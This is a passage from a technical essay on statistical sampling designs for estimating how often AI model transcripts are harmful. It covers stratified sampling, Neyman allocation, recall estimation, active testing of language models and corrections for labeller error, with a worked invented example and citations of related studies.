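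Modellers who did the downsampling themselves know both fractions and can recover the rate from them, but they had already counted the positives.

### A good screen makes harm less rare

The screen in the invented example also makes the assumption of fixed slopes somewhat less plausible, since under that assumption no feature can make positives common. Of the flagged transcripts, 1.6% are positive, compared with 0.002% of the rest (200 in 9.95 million). If the flag is a feature in a logistic model, it multiplies the odds of harm by about 800, giving it a slope of 6.7, compared with 1.79 for tool use.

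The theory replaces $p(1-p)$ with $p$, which introduces little error here because the two differ by less than 2% when $p$ is 1.6%. The approximation would be less accurate with a more precise screen. If the screen caught the same 800 positives by flagging only 1,600 transcripts, half of the flagged transcripts would be positive, and $p(1-p)$ would be half of $p$.

A screen like that is useful for estimating the rate, because the more a screen concentrates the positives in a small group, the more a team can gain by sampling that group heavily.

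### Sampling the flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates

The team cannot select transcripts by label, but it can select them by flag, because the screen runs on every transcript. The flagged and unflagged transcripts then form two strata. Suppose stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ transcripts, of which the team labels a random $n_h$ and finds $k_h$ positives. The estimated number of positives in the whole month is

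$$\hat T=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

This is inverse-probability weighting, since each labelled transcript counts for the $N_h/n_h$ transcripts it represents. As long as the team samples both strata at random, the estimate is unbiased even when the screen is poor, though a poor screen makes it less precise.

The weights are essential because a score pooled over an arbitrary mixture of flagged and unflagged items "estimates no well-defined quantity", as *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) explains. That paper describes a similar design for labelling sentences that express grievances. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen many people but examine only some of them. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, call the resulting error verification bias and compare reweighting with other ways of avoiding it.

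The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\sum_h\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h},\qquad S_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where $p_h$ is the rate in stratum $h$ and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the labels there. (The exact formula subtracts a small amount because the team never labels the same transcript twice.) Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a simple way to find the best division of labels. One more label in stratum $h$ reduces the variance by

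$$\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}.$$

If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in the other, moving a label to that stratum improves the estimate. The best division of labels makes the two reductions equal, so $n_h$ is proportional to $N_hS_h$, the size of the stratum times its standard deviation. This is *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) uses the same idea to choose which machine-scored texts people should code by hand.

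In the invented example, the standard deviation is 0.125 among the flagged transcripts and 0.0045 among the rest. Multiplying each standard deviation by the size of its group gives about 6,270 and 44,610. Dividing the 5,000 labels in that proportion assigns about 617 to flagged transcripts and 4,383 to the others. The relative standard error falls from 141% to 72%.

| Labels on flagged transcripts | Labels on the rest | Relative standard error |
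|---|---|---|
| 25 (the same sampling rate in both strata) | 4,975 | 141% |
| 617 (Neyman allocation) | 4,383 | 72% |
| 2,500 (equal numbers) | 2,500 | 90% |
| 4,000 (in proportion to the positives in each stratum) | 1,000 | 141% |

Dividing the transcripts into strata barely reduces the error on its own, as the first row shows. The improvement comes from sampling flagged transcripts at 28 times the rate of the others, and it depends on a strong screen. If the team could divide the transcripts only by tool use, the best allocation would reduce the relative standard error from 141% to 129%.

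When positives are rare in both strata, a short formula shows what makes a screen useful. Let $f$ be the share of transcripts that the screen flags and $r$ its recall. With Neyman allocation,

$$\frac{\text{variance with the screen}}{\text{variance of a simple random sample}}\approx\left(\sqrt{fr}+\sqrt{(1-f)(1-r)}\right)^2 .$$

In the example, with $f=0.005$ and $r=0.8$, the ratio is about 0.26. The team would need about 65,000 labels instead of about 250,000 for a relative standard error of 20%, but 65,000 labels is still thirteen times the budget.

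Making the screen more precise would help little, because most of the error comes from the positives it misses. As $f$ shrinks, the ratio approaches $1-r$, so even a screen that flagged 800 positives and nothing else would leave the relative standard error at 63%. Raising recall to 95% while still flagging 50,000 transcripts would reduce it to 41%.

The formula also helps explain why some epidemiologists have been unenthusiastic about two-phase surveys, which give everyone a screening questionnaire and then interview a subsample. *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders* (Newman, Shrout and Bland, 1990) modelled these surveys and found that they can make estimates more efficient, but that in some applications the gain is too modest to justify the complexity. A screen that flags a quarter of the population and catches 80% of the cases of a rare condition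 reduces the variance by only about 30%. The safety team's screen reduces it much more because it flags only one transcript in 200.

Neyman allocation requires standard deviations the team doesn't know. A moderately wrong guess increases the standard error only slightly. If the team believed the screen's recall was 95%, it would label 1,173 flagged transcripts instead of 617, and the relative standard error would be 74%. Estimating the standard deviations from a small pilot sample is riskier. A pilot of 500 unflagged transcripts has a 99% chance of containing no positives. Their estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign every remaining label to the flagged transcripts. Morikawa and colleagues found that allocation rules of this kind could lose more than a factor of ten in efficiency after a sparse pilot, and proposed a rule that allows for uncertainty about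 each stratum's variance.

### When no unflagged label is positive

The 72% figure describes the average over all the samples the team might draw, but individual samples can give very different estimates. The 4,383 unflagged labels contain 0.09 positives on average, so in about 92% of samples they contain none. The team then typically finds 10 positives among its 617 flagged labels and estimates a total of about 810. In the other 8% of samples, it finds at least one unflagged positive. Each of these counts for 2,270 transcripts, which raises the estimate to about 3,080 or more. The estimates average 1,000, the correct total, but the team sees only one sample, so its estimate will usually be somewhat too low and occasionally about three times too high.

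The usual confidence interval fails here much as it does for an empty random sample, because the unflagged stratum adds nothing to the estimated standard error. The team would estimate an overall standard error of about 250 transcripts, when the true one is about 720, and would report a 95% interval of roughly 310 to 1,310. Over repeated samples, such intervals would contain the true total only about 79% of the time.

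According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023), even the Wilson interval, a common improvement on the normal one, can contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level. The exact interval contains the true value at least as often as stated.

For the unflagged transcripts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/4,383, or about 6.8 in 10,000. This means up to 6,800 missed positives, although the true number is 200. If the team had ignored the screen and found no positives in 5,000 random labels, the upper bound for the whole month would have been 6,000 positives. Neyman allocation roughly halves the standard error but does not lower the upper bound.

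It does raise the lower bound, since a random sample with no harmful transcripts could not have ruled out zero. Ten positives in 617 labels give an exact 95% interval of about 0.8% to 3.0% for the flagged stratum, or roughly 390 to 1,480 transcripts. Combining the two strata, the team could say with at least 90% confidence that between about 390 and 8,300 of the month's transcripts were harmful.

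The same sample barely constrains recall. With an estimated 810 positives among the flagged transcripts and up to 6,800 among the others, the screen's recall could be as low as 11%. Lawyers face this problem when they search large collections of documents for evidence. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant, which makes recall look perfect when it isn't. This gives people who evaluate their own searches an incentive to take small samples. In one of Webber's examples, true recall was 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31%.

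Webber recommends Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior, a distribution describing which values were plausible beforehand. In Webber's simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. If the unflagged sample had no positives, however, the estimate would depend largely on the prior. Webber's preferred prior has roughly the same effect as adding half a positive to the sample, which for 4,383 labels corresponds to about 1,100 missed transcripts.

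*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal practice on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile to within 2 percentage points. For the safety team, a margin of 2 percentage points on the unflagged transcripts would be 199,000 transcripts, about a thousand times the number of positives the screen missed.

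AI evaluators have met this difficulty with events that are much more common. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had people label flagged and unflagged transcripts and weighted the results to represent the full set. Recall was the hardest quantity to estimate. A scanner for tool failures, run with GPT-5.4, had an estimated recall of 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a usable estimate of recall needs about 100 verified positives. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts were positive, finding that many in a random sample would take about a million labels.

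### Labelling only the flagged transcripts

Since 4,383 labels on unflagged transcripts will probably find nothing, the team may be tempted to spend all 5,000 on flagged ones. It would then find about 80 positives and estimate a total of about 800. The standard error would be about 89 transcripts, or 9% of the true total. The bias would be −20%, the same as if the team had labelled every flagged transcript. Together these give a root mean squared error (the square root of the mean squared error) of

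$$\sqrt{0.20^2+0.09^2}\approx 22\%,$$

compared with 72% for Neyman allocation.

Survey statisticians call this *cut-off sampling*, and national statistical offices often use it for surveys of businesses. Benedetti, Bee and Espa (2010), in *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design*, mention that Statistics Canada's monthly survey of manufacturing left out the establishments that made up the bottom 2% of estimated shipments in each province. They propose scaling up the total to allow for the excluded units. If the excluded total is really a fraction $d$ of the included total $t$, and the statistician uses $\tilde d$ instead, the bias is

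$$(\tilde d-d)\,t .$$

In their framework, $\tilde d$ comes from a source outside the survey, such as the last census. For the invented transcripts, $d$ is 200/800 = 0.25. A team that knew this value could multiply its estimate by 1.25, which would remove the bias and leave a standard error of about 11%.

But the team has no census of harmful transcripts. It might have measured 80% recall on known positives, such as transcripts that testers wrote. Suppose the month held 4,000 real positives and the screen caught only 800 of them, a recall of 20%. The flagged transcripts would look the same as if recall were 80%, so the team would multiply 800 by 1.25 and report 1,000 positives, with a standard error of about 110, when the true number is 4,000.

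Recall could also be 20% because the screen caught only 200 of 1,000 positives. The table compares both cases with the original one. The stratified design still uses 617 flagged and 4,383 unflagged labels, and the other design does not adjust for recall.

| Positives the screen caught | Error, flagged labels only | Error, both strata | Unflagged positives expected in the stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
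| 800 of 1,000 | 22% | 72% | 0.09 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 80% | 135% | 0.35 |
| 800 of 4,000 | 80% | 68% | 1.4 |

(Errors are root mean squared errors, as a share of the true total.)

The second row may be surprising. The flagged-only estimate is about a fifth of the truth, yet it still has the smaller error. To see why, suppose the screen missed $M$ positives. Ignoring the unflagged transcripts costs a squared bias of $M^2$. Sampling them removes the bias but adds a variance of about

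$$\frac{N_0M}{n_0}=\frac{M^2}{m},\qquad m=\frac{n_0M}{N_0},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of unflagged transcripts, $n_0$ is the number of them that the team labels, and $m$ is the number of positives it can expect to find. Sampling the unflagged transcripts can reduce the mean squared error only if $m$ is greater than one. With 4,383 labels, that means the screen must have missed more than about 2,270 positives.

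Mean squared error favours low estimates of rare things, because an estimate can be at most 100% too low but several hundred percent too high. By this measure, a team that labelled nothing and always reported zero would have an error of 100%, lower than the 141% of a simple random sample. But a low estimate is usually the more dangerous mistake for a safety team, so a team with 5,000 labels should not ignore the unflagged transcripts.

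If the team labels only flagged items, it also cannot detect low recall. It would report about 800 in both the first and third rows of the table, although one month was four times as harmful as the other. The stratified sample offers some evidence. The chance of finding no unflagged positives is 92% in the first case and 24% in the third, so finding none favours the better screen by nearly four to one. Finding even one would be a strong reason to look further.

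The choice therefore depends on how the team will use the estimate. Labels on flagged transcripts alone give a good estimate of how many positives the screen caught, which is a lower bound on the total. They can also track monthly changes if recall stays constant, but if harm doubled while recall fell from 80% to 40%, the estimate would not change. To support a claim that the total is below some level, the team would need to label unflagged transcripts, and far more of them than it can afford.

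### What downsampling can still offer

The best argument for the theory is that its central idea still holds. Precision depends on the number of positives and hardly at all on the number of negatives. Neyman allocation helps because it raises the expected number of positives in the team's sample from 0.5 to about 10. However, precision also depends on which stratum the positives come from. Ten positives from a simple random sample would give a relative standard error of about 32%, but the stratified sample gives 72%. In the stratified sample, a flagged positive counts for 81 transcripts and an unflagged one for 2,270, so the estimated total depends heavily on the unflagged stratum, where the team finds almost no positives.

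The theory applies more directly to questions about slopes. Labeling 5,000 flagged transcripts would yield about 80 positives. If 60% of these involved tools, the team could estimate the effect of tool use among flagged transcripts with a standard error of about 0.23. That is larger than the 0.065 obtained with all 1,000 positives, but small enough to detect a sixfold increase in the odds. The result would apply only to flagged transcripts, and if tool use affects whether the screen flags a transcript, the effect there could differ from the effect in the whole month.

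According to the theory, sampling should also be heaviest where positives are most likely. In its simplest form, the rule of Wang and colleagues keeps known negatives at a rate proportional to $p(x)$, their modelled chance of being positive. Neyman allocation also favours likely positives, but less strongly. When positives are rare, it samples each stratum at a rate proportional to the *square root* of the probability. The team therefore labels flagged transcripts at 28 times the rate of the others, rather than the 800 times that sampling in direct proportion to the probability would give.

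The difference arises because the modeller already knows which records are negative, while the team doesn't know whether a transcript is negative before labelling it. In a logistic model, a known negative affects the fit in proportion to $p(x)$. It therefore adds variance proportional to $p(x)^2$ divided by its chance of selection, and the total variance is smallest when that chance is proportional to $p(x)$. An unlabelled transcript is positive with probability $p(x)$, so it adds variance proportional to $p(x)$ divided by its chance of selection, and the total is smallest when that chance is proportional to $\sqrt{p(x)}$.

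A team that used the wrong rule and sampled in proportion to $p(x)$ would put 4,000 labels on flagged transcripts and 1,000 on the others, as in the last row of the allocation table. Its standard error would be exactly the same as if it had ignored the screen and sampled at random.

Downsampling is most useful for building the screen. A screen only has to rank transcripts, so it needs good slopes but not a correct intercept. The team could train one on every positive it has found and a moderate number of random transcripts treated as negatives, then set the threshold to flag as many transcripts as it wants. Mistakes in the screen would not bias a stratified estimate, since the weights depend only on how many transcripts the team sampled from each stratum. Raising the screen's recall from 80% to 95% would reduce the relative standard error from 72% to 41% without any more labels.

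The training positives, though, are mostly ones the old screen flagged. If the 200 it missed differ in kind from the other 800, for instance because they are in a language the screen handles badly, a new screen trained on the 800 may miss them too. The team labels random unflagged transcripts to guard against this, but at one positive per 50,000 labels, it will find very few examples to train on.

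## Studies that choose which items to label and check the result

A safety team never learns the true rate, so it cannot check its own estimate. Researchers who test sampling designs can, because they start with data that people have already labelled in full. They hide the labels, reveal only those for the items a design selects, and compare the resulting estimate with the answer from the complete data, usually repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. Most of these experiments support using a model's predictions to choose what to label. But they estimate different quantities, and in nearly all of them positives are far more common than 1 in 10,000.

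### Slopes and predictions

Zhang and colleagues want accurate slopes. They label a small random sample, the pilot, fit a rough model to it, and then choose each further record with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(x)\,(1-p(x))}\;\left\lVert \Phi^{-1}x\right\rVert .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the pilot model's probability that the record is positive, and $\Phi$ is the information matrix. The square root is the standard deviation of the unknown label, and the second factor measures how much the record can change the estimated slopes. When positives are rare, the square root is close to $\sqrt{p(x)}$, as in Neyman allocation.

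Zhang and colleagues ran logistic simulations with 100,000 records, 20 slopes and a pilot of 500. Over 500 repetitions, their design had a lower mean squared error than uniform random sampling for all four ways of generating the features. In most of them, it also matched an earlier design that looks at every outcome before choosing, so hiding the outcomes lost little accuracy. But where they report the balance of outcomes, the rarer one made up at least about a quarter of the records, and their simulated model had no intercept, so the simulations did not test estimates of how common positives are.

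Predictions are the target for Park and Lee (2026), in *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints*. In their setting, a surrogate has already confirmed some of the positives. A hospital's diagnosis code may identify some patients with depression, for example, while the other records need a reader. Park and Lee keep every confirmed positive and buy labels among the rest, choosing them to minimise log loss on new records. For a logistic model, their rule has the same square root as the one above, but the second factor becomes $\sqrt{x^T\Phi^{-1}x}$, which measures how far a record can move the predictions. (The invented screen could not serve as such a surrogate, since 98.4% of the transcripts it flags are negative.)

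The simulation used 5,000 records, of which 20% were positive, and a surrogate that caught about 40% of the positives. With 200 purchased labels, choosing which records to label gave a log loss of 1,144, compared with 1,446 for random sampling and 1,023 for the true model. But random sampling ranked the records slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.954 against 0.951. Its predicted probabilities were too high, probably because the fit included all the confirmed positives without reweighting. This kind of error shifts the intercept but barely changes the ranking, so the better design depends on whether the user needs probabilities or a ranking.

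The comparison also leaves out the pilot labels. Park and Lee used 400 of them in the simulation, twice the smallest budget. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends counting every pilot label toward the budget, and doing so changes the results on real data. In Park and Lee's test on 3,425 patient records, about 5% of them from people who had had a stroke, their design reached a log loss of 731 with 500 labels, 300 of them from the pilot. Random sampling reached 614 with 400 labels (lower is better). On 767 hospital admissions, 30.7% of them with signs of depression, the two were about equal at 200 labels each (417 and 414). Park and Lee discarded the pilot labels before the final fit, but note that in practice one could reuse them, which would narrow the gap.

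Their proofs require every record's probability of being positive to stay above some fixed positive number as the data set grows. This condition excludes Wang's limit of ever rarer positives, although any finite data set satisfies it if the number is small enough. It also makes errors shrink with the total number of records instead of the number of positives. For unflagged transcripts, where the rate is 1 in 50,000, an approximation built on that condition is hard to trust with a few thousand labels. Park and Lee describe their stroke test as evidence of robustness when outcomes are extremely rare, but the stroke rate there was 5%, which is 500 times the rate of harm in the invented example. Even at 5%, a competing method they tried produced useless predictions.

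### Recall

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that platforms should report recall, along with precision, which is the share of removed items that deserved removal. Their example is a simple keyword filter applied to about 1.7 million comments on news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

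Recall costs far more to measure than accuracy. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, compare the two for a simple random sample of $n$ labels. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ and recall $r$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of items is positive, the standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}\quad\text{for accuracy,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n\,\varepsilon}}\quad\text{for recall.}$$

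The invented screen is wrong about 49,400 of the 10 million transcripts, so its accuracy is 99.5%. With its 5,000 labels, the team could measure that accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points. Measuring the screen's 80% recall with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take 64 positives, and finding that many would mean labeling about 640,000 random transcripts.

Marchant and Rubinstein reduce this cost with *adaptive importance sampling*. Importance sampling gives every item its own chance of selection and then applies inverse-probability weighting. The adaptive version works in stages, using the labels from one stage to improve the probabilities for the next. It starts with the scores from the classifier under evaluation and sorts the items into 256 groups by score. A Bayesian model then updates its estimate for each group as labels arrive, and a positive in one group also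 raises the estimates for neighbouring groups.

The paper's tests are less extreme than the million-to-one imbalances it opens with. They use seven fully labelled data sets, four of which involve deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The most imbalanced has 676,267 pairs of records and about 200 true matches, or one match for every 3,381 non-matches. The main quantity to estimate was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. After 2,000 labels, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the adaptive method's error was the lowest, or statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, on six of the seven data sets. On one set of product listings with one match for every 1,075 non-matches, random sampling and proportionally stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the importance-sampling methods.

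This is the best evidence that a few thousand labels can yield useful estimates from a fixed pool with positives almost as rare as 1 in 10,000. Good scores mattered more than adaptation, since ordinary importance sampling did about as well when the classifier's scores were accurate from the start. In the invented example, adaptation would add little, because labeling unflagged items would rarely turn up a positive for the method to learn from.

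The best sampling probabilities also depend on what is being estimated. If the team knew the true rates in both strata, Marchant and Rubinstein's formula for recall would put about 170 of the 5,000 labels on flagged transcripts, instead of the 617 that are best for estimating the rate, because when recall is high, a missed positive changes it more than a caught one does. For the slope on tool use, the best design would put all 5,000 labels on flagged transcripts if tool use has the same effect in both strata.

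Wei and colleagues tested stratified sampling on the comments that their keyword filter let through, 4.1% of which were toxic. Knowing that percentage makes it possible to calculate the filter's recall. They used a language model trained on 11,000 of the comments to score the rest, then divided those into strata by score. They labelled a pilot sample from each stratum and used the results to approximate Neyman allocation. They counted how many labels each design needed to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value. The best design needed about half as many as random sampling, while the worst saved no labels. When they redefined toxicity so that only about 0.28% of comments qualified, the stratified designs still needed more than 20,000 labels.

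They then applied the method to personal attacks on six Reddit forums, using a classifier trained on a seventh. Nobody knew the true rates there, but the pilots implied that the method would reduce the number of comments to label by 15% to 42%. On the forum with the fewest attacks, where about 1.5% of the visible comments were personal attacks, that number fell from 7,591 to 5,027.

### The error rate itself

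The experiment closest to the safety team's problem is in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), which directly estimates how often a deployed classifier is wrong. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro divide the items into strata and allocate labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, they favour the items with the most suspicious scores when choosing what to label. The error rate ranged from 0.44% to 18.9% across their six data sets.

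The largest gain they highlight came from testing a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong on 99 of 10,000 images. A random sample of 100 images would contain about one error on average. With 100 labels, their design had about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling, which would need roughly 900 labels to be as accurate. Neyman allocation with the invented screen reduces the variance by a factor of about four. To match the ninefold reduction in the digit test, a screen that flagged 50,000 transcripts would need a recall of about 93%.

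Results on other data sets were more modest. On 285 breast cancer records, importance sampling without strata did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores led it to favor the wrong records. Adding strata made the design 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On a second, smaller set of digits, adding strata lowered the relative efficiency from 3.4 to 2.2. A classifier's uncertainty about an answer often predicts its errors well, which helps to explain the ninefold gain. These data sets don't show whether a screen's score predicts the harm it misses equally well.

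### Active testing of language models

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of work *active testing* when it estimates a model's average error on a benchmark. (*Active learning* also involves choosing what to label, but to train a model.) Because large language models are expensive to run and their answers are expensive to grade, recent studies use a cheaper model, called the surrogate, to guide the choice of items.

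In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and did not train it further. They chose each item with a probability proportional to the loss the surrogate predicted for it, and corrected for the unequal probabilities. With up to 400 labels on four text-classification tasks, this reduced error by a median of 32% relative to random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for evaluating a model ten times as large. Positives were rarest in the hate-speech detection task, where they made up 11% of items.

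They also derived an estimate of the method's error from a single run, which a team needs because it will run the method only once. The estimate uses the bootstrap, which redraws samples from the labels already collected. It worked well in their tests, where every item contributes some loss. But when a team estimates a rate, negatives contribute zero. If the team's sample contained no unflagged positives, the redrawn samples wouldn't either, and the bootstrap would miss the largest source of error.

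*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two adaptations of Berrada and colleagues' estimator did no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the target model. These questions were unlikely to be selected, and when one was, its huge weight dominated the estimate. A safety team faces the same problem when its screen scores a harmful transcript as harmless.

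Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with five strata. The surrogate answers every question ten times, and questions on which its answers disagree go into higher strata. The number of labels in a stratum of size $N_h$ is proportional to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right),$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common answer. On four benchmarks, this needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. In one detailed test, its mean squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's, and perfect knowledge of the standard deviations would have lowered that only to 82.8%.

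The added 0.75 keeps the rule from giving too few labels to a stratum that looks safe. But the square root is never more than 0.5, so no stratum can have more than 1.7 times the sampling rate of another, whereas the invented example needs a ratio of 28. Even with the true rates in place of $p_h$, the rule would put only about 29 of the team's 5,000 labels on flagged transcripts. The relative standard error would be 133%, close to the 141% of random sampling. Liu and colleagues tuned the constant on a benchmark where failures are common, and a team would have to choose a much smaller one.

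*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) chooses which test questions to label in stages. It groups the questions by the model's internal activity as it reads them, labels two per group, and then keeps estimating which group's results vary most. The next label goes to a group that looks variable or has few labels so far. Within that group, it picks the question that makes the model's confidence in the labelled questions most like its confidence in the whole group. Across seven data sets and five models, its estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods. But they aren't guaranteed to be unbiased, because the choice within a group isn't random. If harm were rare, nearly every group would start with two negatives and look equally uniform, so the method would spread its labels about evenly.

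How large these gains look depends on the baseline. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* found that the conclusion about one active method changed when the baseline was a simple stratified sample using the same scores instead of a uniform sample. Proportional stratification barely helps when positives are rare, so a safety team should require an active method to beat a stronger baseline, a fixed design that already oversamples flagged transcripts.

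### Pilots that contain no positives

Several of these designs rely on a pilot, and the pilots worked because they contained positives. The table shows the average number of positives each pilot would have contained, first in the study's own data and then at the invented rate.

| Study and data | Pilot labels | Share of the rarer outcome | Expected in the pilot | Expected at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
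| Zhang and colleagues, simulation | 500 | 25% | 125 | 0.05 |
| Park and Lee, stroke records | 300 | 5% | 15 | 0.03 |
| Wei and colleagues, least affected Reddit forum | 400 | 1.5% | 6 | 0.04 |

If only 1 in 10,000 items were positive, each of these pilots would have at least a 95% chance of containing no positives. Without positives, a logistic model with an intercept has no finite best fit, because lowering the intercept always improves the fit. Finding even 15 positives, as the stroke pilot did, would take about 150,000 random labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro call Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating the standard deviation in each stratum would itself take many labels.

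Wei and colleagues add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to the pilot in each stratum. Suppose the safety team labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts as a pilot and finds 8 positives, all of them flagged. Without the imaginary labels, Neyman allocation would give the unflagged stratum no more labels. With them, the estimated rate among unflagged transcripts becomes 1 in 502, which is about 100 times too high, but Neyman allocation then assigns the remaining 4,000 labels to the unflagged stratum. The final split of 500 flagged and 4,500 unflagged transcripts gives a relative standard error of 72%, the same as the ideal allocation to the nearest percent.

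The remedy works so well here because most of the labels should go to unflagged transcripts anyway. With dozens of strata, the imaginary positives would outnumber the real ones and push the allocation towards one proportional to stratum size, which is hardly better than random sampling. Wei and colleagues saw a similar problem in their low-prevalence simulations, where larger pilots helped but additional strata hurt because each stratum had too few pilot labels.

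Marchant and Rubinstein's method starts from the classifier's scores instead of a random pilot. This is more practical for a team whose pilot would find no positives, but the quality of the first allocation then depends on the quality of the scores. The team would benefit from keeping a minimum sampling rate for transcripts scored as harmless, since otherwise one missed positive could receive an enormous weight.

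### Finding failures and counting them

A team may also want examples of harm to study or to train a better screen on. Few studies have tested methods for finding such examples at realistic rates. According to *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), comparisons of active learning with modern language models have mostly used classes that make up at least 5% to 10% of the data. The paper also warns that a classifier can miss whole parts of a rare class while its overall scores look good, which would bias any measurement made with it. Correcting that bias statistically requires a properly drawn labelled sample, which a keyword search will not provide and which is expensive to get for a rare class.

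*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows that a method can succeed at finding failures without improving the estimate of how often they occur. The researchers gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small language models and used an automated judge to mark the outputs. They first collected five outputs per prompt and trained a classifier to rank the prompts that had produced no failure. They then used a separate run of 150 outputs per prompt to identify which of these prompts could fail. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts with hidden failures for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

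In Qwen's top tenth, 40.8% of the prompts failed at least once in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed the first run. Broadwater and Broadwater caution against treating rates among selected prompts as rates for the whole population. Estimating the overall share of unsafe outputs did not require selecting prompts. The share was 7.50% with five outputs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, although the number of prompts known to fail doubled from 771 to 1,554.

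## When the labeller makes mistakes

Broadwater and Broadwater's figure of 7.5% is the rate at which an automated judge flagged outputs as unsafe. It equals the true rate of unsafe outputs only if the judge's false positives and false negatives happen to cancel. Downsampling theory assumes that every label is correct, as did the calculations for the invented team's 5,000 labels. When only 1 transcript in 10,000 is harmful, even a very careful reader makes enough mistakes to distort the estimate.

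### False positives outnumber real ones

Let $p$ be the true rate, $r$ the labeller's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The labeller marks a share $r$ of the positives and a share $f$ of the negatives, so the measured rate is

$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Missed positives can lower the measured rate by at most $p$. False positives raise it by almost $f$, however small $p$ is, because nearly the whole population is negative. Dobi and colleagues, who use this formula to study errors in Pinterest's estimates, give an example in which $p$ and $f$ are both 0.1%. With perfect recall, the measured rate is almost 0.2%, and about half of the detections are false. Lowering recall to 90% reduces the measured rate only to 0.19%.

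Now use the invented screen as the labeller. It wrongly flags 49,200 of the 9,999,000 negatives, so $f$ is about 0.492%:

$$0.8\times0.0001+0.00492\times0.9999\approx0.005 .$$

The screen would report a rate of 0.5%, fifty times the truth, although it is right about 99.5% of the transcripts. (A classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of them.)

These errors also distort the slope, which downsampling otherwise preserves. If the screen's recall and false positive rate are the same with and without tools, it flags 0.516% of the transcripts with tool use and 0.496% of the others. Tool use multiplies the odds of harm by six, but it multiplies the odds of being flagged by only 1.04. A modeller who kept every flagged transcript as a "positive" and downsampled the rest would therefore estimate the wrong slope, with a small standard error that makes the estimate look reliable.

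Mohl and colleagues note that false positives matter much less when people check each flag and discard the wrong ones. This works only if there are few enough flags to check.

People make false positives too. Suppose the team's readers recognise every positive but wrongly mark 1 negative in 1,000. In the stratified design, the 4,383 unflagged labels would contain about 4.4 false positives and 0.09 real positives on average, and each would count for 2,270 transcripts. The team would estimate about 11,000 harmful transcripts on average instead of 1,000. False positives have much less effect if the team labels only flagged transcripts. Among 5,000 of those, there would be about 5 false positives and 80 real positives, which would raise the estimate by 6%.

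The stratified sample would contain only about 15 transcripts marked positive, so a second person could read all of them. If the two readers' mistakes were independent, the combined false positive rate would fall to 1 in a million, or about 10 false positives in the whole month. But both readers may well misjudge the same borderline transcript, and rereading the positives would not find any that the first reader missed.

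### Subtracting the expected errors

A team that knows $r$ and $f$ can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the exact values for the invented screen, it turns 0.5% back into 1 in 10,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to language models that grade other models' outputs. They estimate $r$ and $f$ from a calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled, and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates:

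$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_0}+p^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n_1}}{(r-f)^2}.$$

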